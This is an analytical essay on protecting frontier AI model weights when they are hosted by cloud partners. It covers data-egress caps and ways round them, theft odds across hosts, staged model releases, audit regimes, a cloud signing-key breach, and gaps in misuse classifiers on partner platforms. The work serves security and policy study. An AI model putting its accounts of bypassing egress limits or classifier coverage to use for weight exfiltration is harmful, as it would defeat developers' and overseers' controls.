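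In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave its systems as part of ASL-3, calling them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. Setting up the limits also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It saw the limits as a step towards possibly keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the limits first among its notable security controls, but it has not published the speeds it allows.

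A busy service can't run under the lower cap of 100 kilobytes per second. If each answer is sent at about 50 word fragments per second and each fragment takes about four bytes, one answer needs 200 bytes per second, so the cap would limit the whole service to 500 answers at a time. Sending 50,000 answers at once would require 10 megabytes per second, even before counting the extra data that networks add to each message. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the weights in 2.3 days.

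A thief couldn't use all of that capacity without slowing the answers down, which customers would notice. But the developer has to set the cap for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. If customers used six of the ten megabytes per second on average, a thief could use the other four to copy the weights out in about six days.

The developer can tighten the cap by applying a separate one to each group of machines that runs one copy of the model. If 500 groups shared the 50,000 answers equally, each would need only 20 kilobytes per second, and a thief who had broken into one group would need more than three years. A thief who controlled all 500 could take a different part of the weights from each and again finish in 2.3 days. Separate caps therefore work well against an intruder confined to one group but poorly against an administrator who can reach every machine.

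On Bedrock, that administrator would work for AWS, which would also have to set the cap, watch for suspicious traffic and decide when to make exceptions. AWS would need some exceptions for ordinary work, such as copying the weights to new servers or to another region. Anthropic's list of nine controls for partners doesn't include egress limits, though its contracts may. On Foundry, Anthropic operates the inference, but where Claude runs on Azure's own machines, Microsoft presumably still controls the outer network.

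A cap on outbound data that the host operates can help against an outside thief, whom the host also wants to stop. It does little against the host itself, whose staff could raise the limit, copy the weights to another machine behind the cap, or carry them out on a disk.

Anthropic has suggested, as a possible future feature, putting an additional egress limit in the trusted loader, the program that handles the decrypted weights. It does not appear to have announced that the feature is in use. The limit would address part of the problem because the key server checks the loader's code, so a host that removed the limit would change the code's fingerprint and would not receive the key. The host could still copy the encrypted weights between servers at full speed, since the limit would apply only to what left the loader. The limit would not help against someone who read the weights directly from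 the hardware, bypassing the loader's network connection.

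## The case for keeping the most capable models in fewer places

A developer can choose how many hosts receive a model's weights, even if neither contracts nor hardware can fully stop a host from copying them. It could offer ordinary models through every cloud that wants to sell them and keep the most dangerous ones at a few well-guarded sites. Habryka reasoned similarly when he treated the Foundry partnership as making Anthropic's problem worse. OpenAI accepts the idea for data centres abroad, saying that some models may be unsuitable for some places.

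### How the risk grows with the number of hosts

Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 1% chance per year of having its copy of the weights stolen in a break-in, and that break-ins at different hosts are independent. The probability that all n hosts avoid theft for a year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 3% for three hosts and 9.6% for ten. Over five years, the chance for three hosts is about 14%. The chance of at least one theft is the right thing to calculate because a single theft gives the thief a complete copy that no one can take back.

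Real hosts vary in security. Suppose a developer uses three hosts, each with a 1% chance of a break-in, and adds a fourth with a 5% chance. The chance of a break-in at one or more hosts rises from 3% to 7.8%, about as much as if the developer had added five more 1% hosts. The choice of hosts can therefore matter more than the number, which is a reason to take Anthropic's worry about the uneven security of its computing suppliers seriously.

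The hosts' risks are also unlikely to be independent. Clouds buy many of the same processors, and a developer sends each of them much the same software, so a flaw in either could expose every copy at once. If half of each host's 1% risk comes from shared flaws and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one theft is about 2% for three hosts and 5.4% for ten. If all the risk were shared, ten hosts would be no more dangerous than one. The simple sum probably overstates how much a developer reduces the risk by dropping hosts.

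A group that fails to steal a model from Amazon can try Google next, using whatever it has learned. More groups will also target a more capable model, which is the best reason for treating the strongest models differently from the rest. If the extra attempts raised the yearly chance of theft at each host from 1% to 3%, the chance of losing the weights from at least one of three hosts would be 8.7% a year.

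A large cloud may be better defended than the developer. The big cloud companies have guarded bank and government data for many years, design much of their own equipment, and can spread the cost of a large security team over millions of customers. Amazon (2026) claims "zero operator access at the chip" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on Bedrock. If the developer's machines had a 3% chance of a break-in and the cloud's had 0.5%, moving the model entirely to the cloud would cut the risk to a sixth. But the developer's researchers need the weights to train and study the model, so the developer normally keeps its own copy, and adding the cloud's copy raises the risk from 3% to about 3.5%. That increase may be worth accepting for a large new market.

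### Why developers want to be on several clouds

Large companies often commit to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount. A bank that has promised AWS $50 million owes the money even if it buys less. OpenAI's models on Bedrock count toward such commitments and cost the same as they do directly from OpenAI, according to Amazon, so the bank can buy them with money it has already committed. Its security and purchasing departments have also already approved AWS. A developer whose models aren't on AWS has to persuade those departments to approve a new supplier, and may lose the sale to a rival whose models are.

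For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited which clouds could sell OpenAI's models, for commercial rather than security reasons. Claw Times' *OpenAI Models, Codex, and Managed Agents Launch on Amazon Bedrock* reported that OpenAI revised the agreement to end Microsoft's exclusivity in April 2026, one day before its models appeared on Bedrock.

Developers also need more computers than any one supplier can easily provide. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. The deal was worth tens of billions of dollars and was expected to bring more than a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. The next month, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, in addition to what it spends with Amazon. OpenAI committed $250 billion to Azure in October 2025 and $38 billion to AWS in November. Anthropic was still short of capacity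 when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use of the model until Anthropic had enough computers.

These purchases weaken the case for keeping models in fewer places, because a developer that serves its own customers from rented machines has to put the weights on them. If Anthropic took Claude off Google's platform but kept renting Google's TPUs for its own service, the weights could still be in Google's buildings. Anthropic would control more of the software around the weights, but Google's technicians could still reach the machines.

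Laws on where companies may keep data also lead developers to host models in more places. European data protection law lets companies send personal data outside the EU only under certain conditions, and India's central bank has required since 2018 that payment firms store payment data only in India. These rules don't dictate where the weights are kept, but if customers can't send their data to the model, the developer has to host a copy of the weights where the data is. One copy in Virginia might be technically enough to serve the whole world, but a customer in Frankfurt or Mumbai may not be able to use it lawfully, or may not want the legal work involved.

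Customers pay more to control where their requests are processed. Microsoft charges $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for GPT-6 Astra if it can process the request anywhere, and $11 if the request must stay in the United States. Bedrock's documentation for OpenAI's model lists one endpoint available only in Oregon and another that can route requests across the United States or worldwide. The global option suggests that copies of Astra are already hosted in several countries.

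Classified networks have no ordinary internet connection, so a model that governments want to use on them has to run inside them. Anthropic therefore has to let Amazon's secret clouds hold a copy of Claude Gov. That copy may be one of Anthropic's safer ones, and in February 2026 Claude Gov was less capable than the best model on the ordinary clouds.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access much more than usual. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws in important software, and it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Eleven launch partners,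 including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Those few organisations could use the model on the same four platforms as Anthropic's ordinary commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists them as the company's own service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the model on 7 April for selected customers only, and Google Cloud did the same that day. Amazon and Google therefore probably held the weights of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Microsoft probably didn't, because Foundry was still sending Claude requests to Anthropic's infrastructure at the time.

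Glasswing thus limited who could use the model, but put little visible limit on which companies stored it. Limiting users does leave each host with fewer machines to guard, because some fifty organisations need far fewer servers than the general public. But having fewer users would not have stopped a thief who got into one of those machines. The limit on users was also imperfect, since contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors gained access to the model without permission that same month.

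According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August report that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. A developer that limits who can use a model therefore has more reason to worry about where the weights are kept.

### One set of weights under two names

On 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched that model's successor as two products. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing's members with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. When a classifier detects that a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

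Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. It had some evidence for this, since outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These safeguards and tests concern misuse by people with accounts, and they don't show whether a host can keep the weights safe.

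Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so every host of Fable 5 also stores what a thief would need to run Mythos 5. AWS (2026) sells Fable 5 through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, and Anthropic described the model as available "everywhere". AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* calls that version a preview with limited access, but only customer access is limited. Anthropic made its most capable weights at least as widely available to hosts as before, while tightly controlling who could use them without safeguards.

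After the launch, Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both products. It could do this because it controls who may use them, but suspending access doesn't delete a host's copy. Anthropic kept the split in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it says have the strongest cyber abilities of any models it has released.

The strictest way to limit a model's reach is not to release it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has an internal model, known as Model 2, that it has no plans to release. Such a model does not need to be on a marketplace, but if Anthropic runs it on rented machines, the weights are still in another company's building.

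### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in stages, but much faster. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for approved defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Microsoft also began offering it to selected Foundry customers on 3 September. AWS made the model, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, five days after the first limited release.

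Five days is long enough to notice a fault in the service or an obvious jailbreak, but too short to learn much about how well a host protects weights, and OpenAI did not present the stages as a test of that. The limit that remained after the stages ended applies to what users can do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers gets the most advanced cyber features.

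OpenAI had already put specialised cyber models on Amazon's cloud in August. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved customers. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. Anyone who stole Red's weights would have few refusals to remove before using them.

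| Model | Who could use it | Where they could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anyone, with classifiers | Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS; "everywhere", according to Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Existing users of Mythos Preview | Bedrock; other platforms unconfirmed |
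| OpenAI's Daybreak models, on AWS since August 2026 | Approved security customers | Bedrock, among others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Selected organisations, then paying customers within days | OpenAI's own service, Foundry, Bedrock |

### Who loses when access is limited

Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, three of which also host Claude. They could search their own products for flaws with Mythos Preview, which a small software firm or a regional hospital could not get. Lacking access is unlikely to protect the hospital from attackers, and it probably has fewer people to fix its systems. Restricting access may also give the partners a commercial advantage, since the model was strong at general programming as well as security.

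Anthropic replies, in part, that these companies maintain software that billions of people depend on, so a flaw fixed at Microsoft or in Linux also protects the hospital. It promised to share what it learned and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By June it had expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. It also plans a programme that security organisations can apply to join, and a similar one for biologists.

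The argument about shared software is strong for widely used products, but much weaker for the hospital's own code or a badly configured server. The public release of Fable 5 does not fill this gap, because its classifiers send security questions to a weaker model. Vetting more defenders and giving them access helps more. OpenAI has gone further in this direction by expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, as TestingCatalog reported. But checking thousands of people is harder than checking fifty companies, and a single wrong approval gives an attacker the tool.

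The blog rud.is complains that Mythos 5 stays invitation-only while equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 are freely available. If that were right, the restriction would mostly inconvenience honest people. But the blog presents the comparison as an opinion and gives no test results.

This objection is much weaker against limits on where the weights are stored. Anthropic could give thousands of defenders access to Mythos 5 and still run it with one host, if that host had enough computers. A hospital that kept its records on another cloud would need a second account, and some customers with strict rules about data would be unable to use the model. But to reduce the number of copies, Anthropic would also have to keep Fable 5 off the other clouds and give up much of the revenue it expected to earn there.

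## Whether a developer can check what a partner does

A developer that puts its weights on several clouds has to find out whether each cloud company keeps its promises. It can read reports by the company's auditors, send its own inspectors, or share an inspection with other customers. Anthropic did not say in its May 2025 account of ASL-3 which of these it uses. Its policy at the time called for "a sampling-based audit" of whether security controls work, and extended this to copies held by partners. But the list of nine controls for partners does not specify who commissions the penetration tests or who reads the logs. Karnofsky's comment about vetting suggests that Anthropic does some checking of its partners.

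### SOC 2 reports

Large cloud companies usually give customers a SOC 2 report, which contains an accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria. These are mostly goals, such as keeping unauthorised people out, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. ControlForge's *SOC 2*, a guide for practitioners, explains that a Type 1 report covers only whether the controls are suitably designed, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The period is typically six to twelve months.

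Suppose a host's engineers asked to log in to its model servers 2,000 times during the year. The auditor takes the list of requests, picks 25 at random and looks for proof that a second engineer approved each one. If 100 of the 2,000 had no approval, the auditor has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one had no approval, the chance is 1.25%. A clean result is good evidence that the engineers usually follow the rule, but a thief may need to break it only once. The auditor also works from the host's own list, which would not include a login that bypassed the request system.

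The report may also leave out the companies that the host or developer depends on. Anthropic, for example, has its own Type 2 report and rents many of the machines it uses. The auditor excludes a supplier's controls under the carve-out method, as Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains, but tests them under the inclusive method. Either way, the company has to disclose that it uses the supplier, according to the audit firm Schellman.

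A company that carves out a supplier must still monitor it, and the auditor examines that monitoring, according to HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization*. HBS recommends a carve-out when the supplier has its own report on the exact services in use, and the inclusive method otherwise. But the inclusive method requires the supplier to give the auditor full access. Linford & Company, another audit firm, warns that this can take long negotiations unless the companies are related or have already agreed to it by contract. Amazon has little reason to open its data centres to Anthropic's auditor when it can offer its own report.

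Another AICPA examination, the cybersecurity risk management examination, does not allow this choice. According to a table published by the U.S. Department of Labor, a company that undergoes it has to describe all the controls in its programme, including those a third party performs. If Anthropic commissioned one, it would have to include the controls its hosts perform.

Auditors write SOC 2 reports mainly for a company's customers, but on Bedrock Anthropic is a supplier. Amazon lists Bedrock as covered by its SOC 2 reports, which gives the insurer in the earlier example some assurance about its claims letters. Anthropic also needs to know whether the auditor looked at the accounts where Amazon keeps the model. The answer should be in the full report, which Amazon shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

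### Certificates and penetration tests

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business to include, identifies the risks there, and chooses controls to deal with them. An outside body then certifies that the company does this properly, normally for three years with a shorter check each year. The certificate applies only to the parts named in its scope statement, so a company could get one for its head office and support desk without anyone examining the servers that run a model. The statement of applicability lists the standard's 93 reference controls and gives the company's reasons for using or omitting each. A developer should ask for both the scope statement and the statement of applicability, because a certification logo on a website doesn't show which parts of the business are covered or which controls are used.

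The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a register called STAR. At Level 1, a cloud company fills in a questionnaire about its own security and publishes the answers. At Level 2, an outside auditor checks the company against the alliance's list of cloud controls, usually as part of an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit. A Level 2 certificate therefore adds detail to that audit but is not a wholly separate check.

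The Cloud Security Alliance has since written a list of controls for AI, and its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) explain how an auditor should apply the list to companies that host AI systems. In many of the steps, the auditor only reads policies and confirms that managers reviewed them within the past year. For secure software development, the auditor also interviews staff and inspects samples of code, test reports and repair records. The list has a section on model security, so an auditor using it is probably more likely to check how the weights are protected than one using the other lists. But a host with an ordinary STAR certificate may never have been audited against it.

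Penetration testing is the check that comes closest to an actual theft attempt. A host rarely shares the full findings with customers, and usually provides a short summary with the dates, the systems tested and the number of serious flaws still open. The result depends on how hard the testers tried and what they were trying to get. Three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. The attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop has about ten people and several months, which is roughly 170 person-weeks if they take four months, so a host that passes the test could still be vulnerable to that attacker.

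Each of these kinds of evidence could cover model weights if the host and its auditor chose to include them, though none was meant for that.

| Evidence | What it must include to cover the weights | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The accounts and servers that hold the model | One improper login outside the sample |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Model hosting in the scope statement, and weights among the assets at risk | Controls that the host manages properly but that would not stop a skilled thief |
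| CSA STAR Level 2 | The same systems, preferably checked against the AI controls | Changes after the audit |
| Penetration test summary | An attempt to take the weights, starting from an ordinary employee's account | Attackers with more time, or with physical access |

### Visiting four sites out of forty

A developer may want to have the data centres inspected. Suppose a host runs the model at 40 sites and an auditor visits four at random. If one site is deficient, perhaps because its guards don't check badges, the auditor has a 4/40, or 10%, chance of visiting it. If five are deficient, the chance of missing them all is 35/40 × 34/39 × 33/38 × 32/37, or about 57%, so the auditor has about a 43% chance of visiting at least one.

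If five of the 40 sites are bad, the auditor would need to visit 18 to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them, or 38 if only one is bad. An auditor who visited four different sites each year would need ten years to see them all. These figures also assume that the auditor always spots the problem at a bad site. If the auditor notices a lax guard only half the time, the chance of finding a single bad site in a year falls from 10% to 5%.

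If new sites are more likely to have problems, the auditor can improve the odds of finding the bad site by focusing on them. If the bad site is among the ten newest, visiting four of those ten gives a 40% chance of reaching it. Anthropic has a reason to focus on new sites, since it attributed part of its growing security problem to new computing capacity coming online.

Visits are most useful for checking things that vary by building, such as guards, cameras and the destruction of old disks. If all 40 sites load the same faulty software, the auditor could find the fault at any one of them, or from an office, so it makes sense to examine shared software centrally.

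### Getting in, and trusting what the host shows

Hosts don't like individual customers inspecting them. In HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance*, a speaker from Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, recalled asking an American cloud company for a full audit, as its regulator required. He said the request was "not compatible with their culture". The hosts' reluctance is reasonable, because they have many customers and every visitor to a data centre is a small security risk. The speaker also admitted that his company was too small to audit a provider the size of AWS or Microsoft on its own.

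An inspector who gets in still depends heavily on the host's own records. The host keeps the log of who entered the server room, and in Habryka's scenario the host's staff alter it. The inspector can compare the log with camera footage and repair tickets, though the host keeps those too, and can check whether the log correctly recorded their own visit. The host could also send the developer each log entry as it is made, which would expose later changes but not visits that were never logged. Remote attestation comes from a chip, so it depends less on the host's records, but it doesn't show who entered the server room.

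Remote inspections depend even more on what the host chooses to show. Urbas (2021), in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, described how Google Cloud completed a joint audit by European financial firms without any visits in 2020. This was sensible during the pandemic, and an auditor can review policies and software settings well by video, but video is a poor way to find physical security lapses such as a propped-open server-room door.

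Audit results also go out of date quickly. An auditor may confirm in March that a network rule stops traffic from leaving the model's servers, and an engineer may change the rule in April. Companies often cover the gap between reports with a letter from managers stating that nothing important has changed. A developer could instead have software read the host's settings every hour, but the developer would have to trust that the host's systems returned complete and accurate data. Deloitte's *The Shift to Cloud Auditing* lists this as a challenge for auditors. The paper promotes a monitoring product that Deloitte offers with Amazon, so Deloitte had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of relying on Amazon's data.

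Hosts have suppliers of their own. A cloud company may lease part of a building from a property company that employs the guards, or send broken equipment to an outside repair firm. A developer that inspects only the cloud company could miss what these suppliers do. To check them too, it would need the host to get inspection rights from its suppliers, which is another form of flow-down.

Finally, the results are usually secret, with good reason, since a list of unfixed flaws would help a thief. Outsiders therefore can't tell a developer that knows a great deal about its hosts from one that never checked.

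### Audit rights for European banks

European banks and insurers faced many of the same obstacles, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now helps them. It has applied since January 2025 and covers their contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, such as processing payments, the contract must give the bank and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 30.3(e)(i)*.

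A supplier can't easily use contract terms to weaken these rights. *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, allows the parties to agree on a maximum number of audits but doesn't allow the supplier to impose one. The bank must still be able to carry out an extra audit when it needs to, for instance if it doubts that the supplier is following the contract.

Banks may use certificates and the supplier's audit reports, but they may not rely on these alone over time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets eight conditions for using them. The bank must be satisfied with the supplier's audit plan and the auditor's competence. It must make sure that current and future reports cover the systems and controls it considers important, and keep checking that the reports are up to date. The audit must follow a recognised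 standard and test whether the main controls work in practice, which a Type 1 SOC 2 report doesn't do. The bank also needs contractual rights to ask for a wider audit and to carry out its own.

An AI developer could copy most of this into a hosting contract. It could require the audit to cover the model's accounts, the servers and the staff who can log in to them, and refuse to accept any certificate that left them out. This would address the biggest weakness of general certificates without the need for a new standard.

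Banks share audits to spread the cost. Deutsche Börse helped start the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which had more than 40 member institutions by the time of the HashiCorp talk. According to Deutsche Börse Group's *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, the cloud provider waives its confidentiality terms so that members can discuss the evidence with each other. Auditors from the member firms do the audit together, and each firm forms its own opinion from the full results. *DORA 252*, from the EU's insurance regulator EIOPA, confirms that firms may share an audit this way as long as each keeps the right to carry out its own.

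AWS reported that the group audited it between February and December 2024, with all fieldwork on site at two locations, one in Europe and one in North America. The subjects examined included access by privileged staff, changes to systems, security incident response and supplier management, all of which would matter for model weights too. But the audit covered only "selected AWS services", and AWS did not name them or give any findings in its announcement.

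A separate audit for German insurers was narrower. AWS announced in March 2026 that 36 insurers, with over 63% of the German market by premiums, had shared one outside auditor. The auditor reviewed AWS's Frankfurt region through video calls and a secure website for documents. AWS checked the report for factual accuracy before the auditor finalized it, and only the insurers and their regulators may read it. Two representatives of the insurers attended interviews for the first time. They called the audit efficient, though it took a lot of planning.

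The EU has also begun to supervise the largest suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025, its three financial regulators published a list of suppliers they consider critical (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft (Reuters, *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*, 2025). The regulators can demand information from these companies, inspect them and issue recommendations (Mondaq, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*).

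This power is weaker outside the EU. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* describes an agreement under which the EU's regulators can inspect a supplier's British premises only if the supplier consents and the British authorities do not object. The EU's regulators typically give the British regulators three to six weeks' notice, and a host that has to consent to an inspection has time to prepare for it.

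Even in the EU, firms do not always have the rights the law requires. Malta's financial regulator found that some firms' contracts lacked some of the required terms and that a few suppliers had no formal contract, according to The Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026).

DORA is also mainly meant to keep banks running, and we can learn little about theft from its results. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reported that financial firms recorded 3,383 major incidents in 2025. About 29% started with a failure at a supplier, but only about 10% of all incidents were related to cybersecurity. A bank notices within minutes when its payment system fails, but a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

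AI developers would find it harder than banks to demand audits. A European bank can tell Amazon that the law forbids it to sign without audit rights, and Amazon knows that every other European bank must ask for the same rights. Anthropic has no such law to cite. It could join OpenAI and others in a shared audit of Amazon, but these companies compete, and there are far fewer of them than banks. They would probably need an independent auditor to keep each developer's technical details from the others.

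Developers may get some of the evidence through their customers. On 31 July 2026 the EU's financial regulators set out what they expect from firms that face risks from advanced AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that this created no new duties for AI companies, but that banks will demand more from them by contract, including audit and inspection rights. An insurer that used Claude on Bedrock for a critical function could therefore have a legal right, which Anthropic lacks, to inspect Amazon's service. The insurer would use that right to protect its own data and operations, and would have little reason to ask about the model's weights.

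### The Pentagon's rules for contractors' clouds

For years, contractors and their cloud companies also disagreed about what "equivalent" to FedRAMP Moderate meant in the Pentagon's clause. In a December 2023 memorandum, the Pentagon said that a cloud service without a FedRAMP authorisation counts as equivalent only if an assessor recognised by FedRAMP finds that it meets every requirement in the baseline. The cloud company must give the contractor the supporting documents, including the assessor's report.

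The clause also gives the government a right to investigate that ordinary certificates don't provide. After a cyber incident, the contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, if the Pentagon asks, provide access to the equipment for a forensic examination. The contractor must also ensure that its cloud company meets the same duties. A similar term in a hosting contract would help a developer work out whether a thief had taken the weights, as long as someone noticed the break-in.

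For a long time, defence contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. Many overstated it, so the Pentagon created a certification programme called CMMC, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. The next phase is due to start in November 2026. Many contractors that handle sensitive data will then need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years, and a senior official will have to state each year that the contractor still complies. The official has a personal reason to check, because a false statement carries a risk of prosecution for fraud.

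Even these rules did not fully reveal who was working on the Pentagon's own clouds. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. The engineers could not log in, so they told American "digital escorts" what to type. Some of the escorts lacked the skill to recognise a harmful command. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft had submitted did not mention engineers in China. After the story appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work. Because every command involved two people, the arrangement could have passed an auditor's check for a second person while giving much less protection than an auditor would expect from one.

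### Microsoft and the stolen signing key

Microsoft's cloud email service had SOC 2 reports, an ISO 27001 certificate and FedRAMP authorisation when Chinese hackers broke into it in May 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks, reported in April 2024 that the hackers had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

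The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft used such keys to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone with the key could forge a pass. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. It had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process contributed to a large outage. The Board found that other cloud companies had automatic key replacement and further protections that Microsoft lacked.

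The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. In June 2023 it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in detailed logs that Microsoft included only in its more expensive plans. A developer whose model runs on Bedrock is worse off than even the customers on cheaper plans, because it cannot buy access to the logs.

By the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 it had said in a blog post that the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It later realised it had no evidence that the file had contained the key, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The Board blamed "a cascade of avoidable errors" and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

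A signing key is far smaller than a model's weights, so an egress limit that would slow the theft of weights would not protect a key. But a thief can copy either one without the owner losing it, and this case shows how little of the theft an owner may be able to reconstruct afterwards. Outside auditors had examined Microsoft regularly for years to certify it, yet they did not get it to replace a key that should already have expired.

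Microsoft has since expanded its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It also made more detailed logs available to customers at no extra charge. By 2025 it reported that it had moved the signing of passes into specialised hardware and confidential virtual machines and was replacing the keys automatically. These are serious improvements to the things that failed, though most of the evidence for them comes from Microsoft. They deserve considerable weight in judging whether Claude is safe on Azure today.

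In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The Board had been investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. If someone stole a model from a cloud company now, the developer could not count on a similar public investigation.

### Liability and reputation

Some would argue that developers don't need to inspect their hosts so closely, because a host that lost a valuable model might lose customers, and the developer could sue. The host also knows its own systems far better than any visiting auditor, so penalizing it for failures may be more efficient than checking its work. Most companies trust their cloud providers on roughly this basis, and serious thefts by or through the providers are rare.

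Liability works less well for model weights because a theft could do so much damage. Ordinary cloud contracts often limit a provider's liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a hosting contract limits damages to $50 million, the yearly chance of a theft is 1%, and investigators trace half of all thefts to the host. The host's expected liability is then $250,000 a year, enough to pay for only a few security engineers. Anthropic may have negotiated a much higher limit, but even that probably wouldn't cover the harm to others if a thief used the model to help make a biological weapon.

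Reputation can matter more than a lawsuit, since a host could lose far more in future business than any contract would make it pay. Microsoft's experience gives mixed support for this. Its cloud business kept growing after the 2023 break-in, and the US government remained a major customer, partly because moving to another provider is slow and expensive. But Microsoft changed its security substantially after the public criticism. Much of that criticism came from a government board that had seen internal evidence and was free to publish what it found. An auditor's report that only customers can read would have put much less pressure on the company.

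## Whether safeguards and oversight carry over to a partner's platform

Badge checks and login records do not stop a criminal from opening an account and asking Claude for help with a weapon. The developer has to rely on its safeguards against misuse, which have to work on Amazon's and Google's machines as well as on its own.

Anthropic addressed this briefly in its May 2025 account of ASL-3, writing that its blocking classifiers were consistent across environments and its access controls were uniform. Its bug bounty and its searches of criminal forums for jailbreaks do not depend on where the model runs. Offline monitoring and rapid response (strengthening the classifiers after someone finds a jailbreak) also covered every environment, but with "some technical implementation differences", which Anthropic did not describe.

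### Classifiers on other companies' machines

The classifiers are probably the easiest safeguard to move, because they are language models that a host can load alongside Claude, and they can block an answer without a connection to Anthropic. To train them, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses and uses in between, and had a model generate example conversations for each. In May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

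Anthropic also regularly sends identical sets of test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and verifies that all three block the same content. It can presumably do this as an ordinary customer, without access to the accounts that Amazon keeps closed to it. This is better evidence than an auditor's report because Anthropic sees the result itself.

But the test covers only the route its prompts take. If a setting switched the classifiers off for one group of customers, tests run from Anthropic's test account would not detect it. The February list of platforms also left out Azure. That hardly mattered while Foundry sent requests to Anthropic's own infrastructure, but Claude now runs on Azure's machines too, and that version needs the same test.

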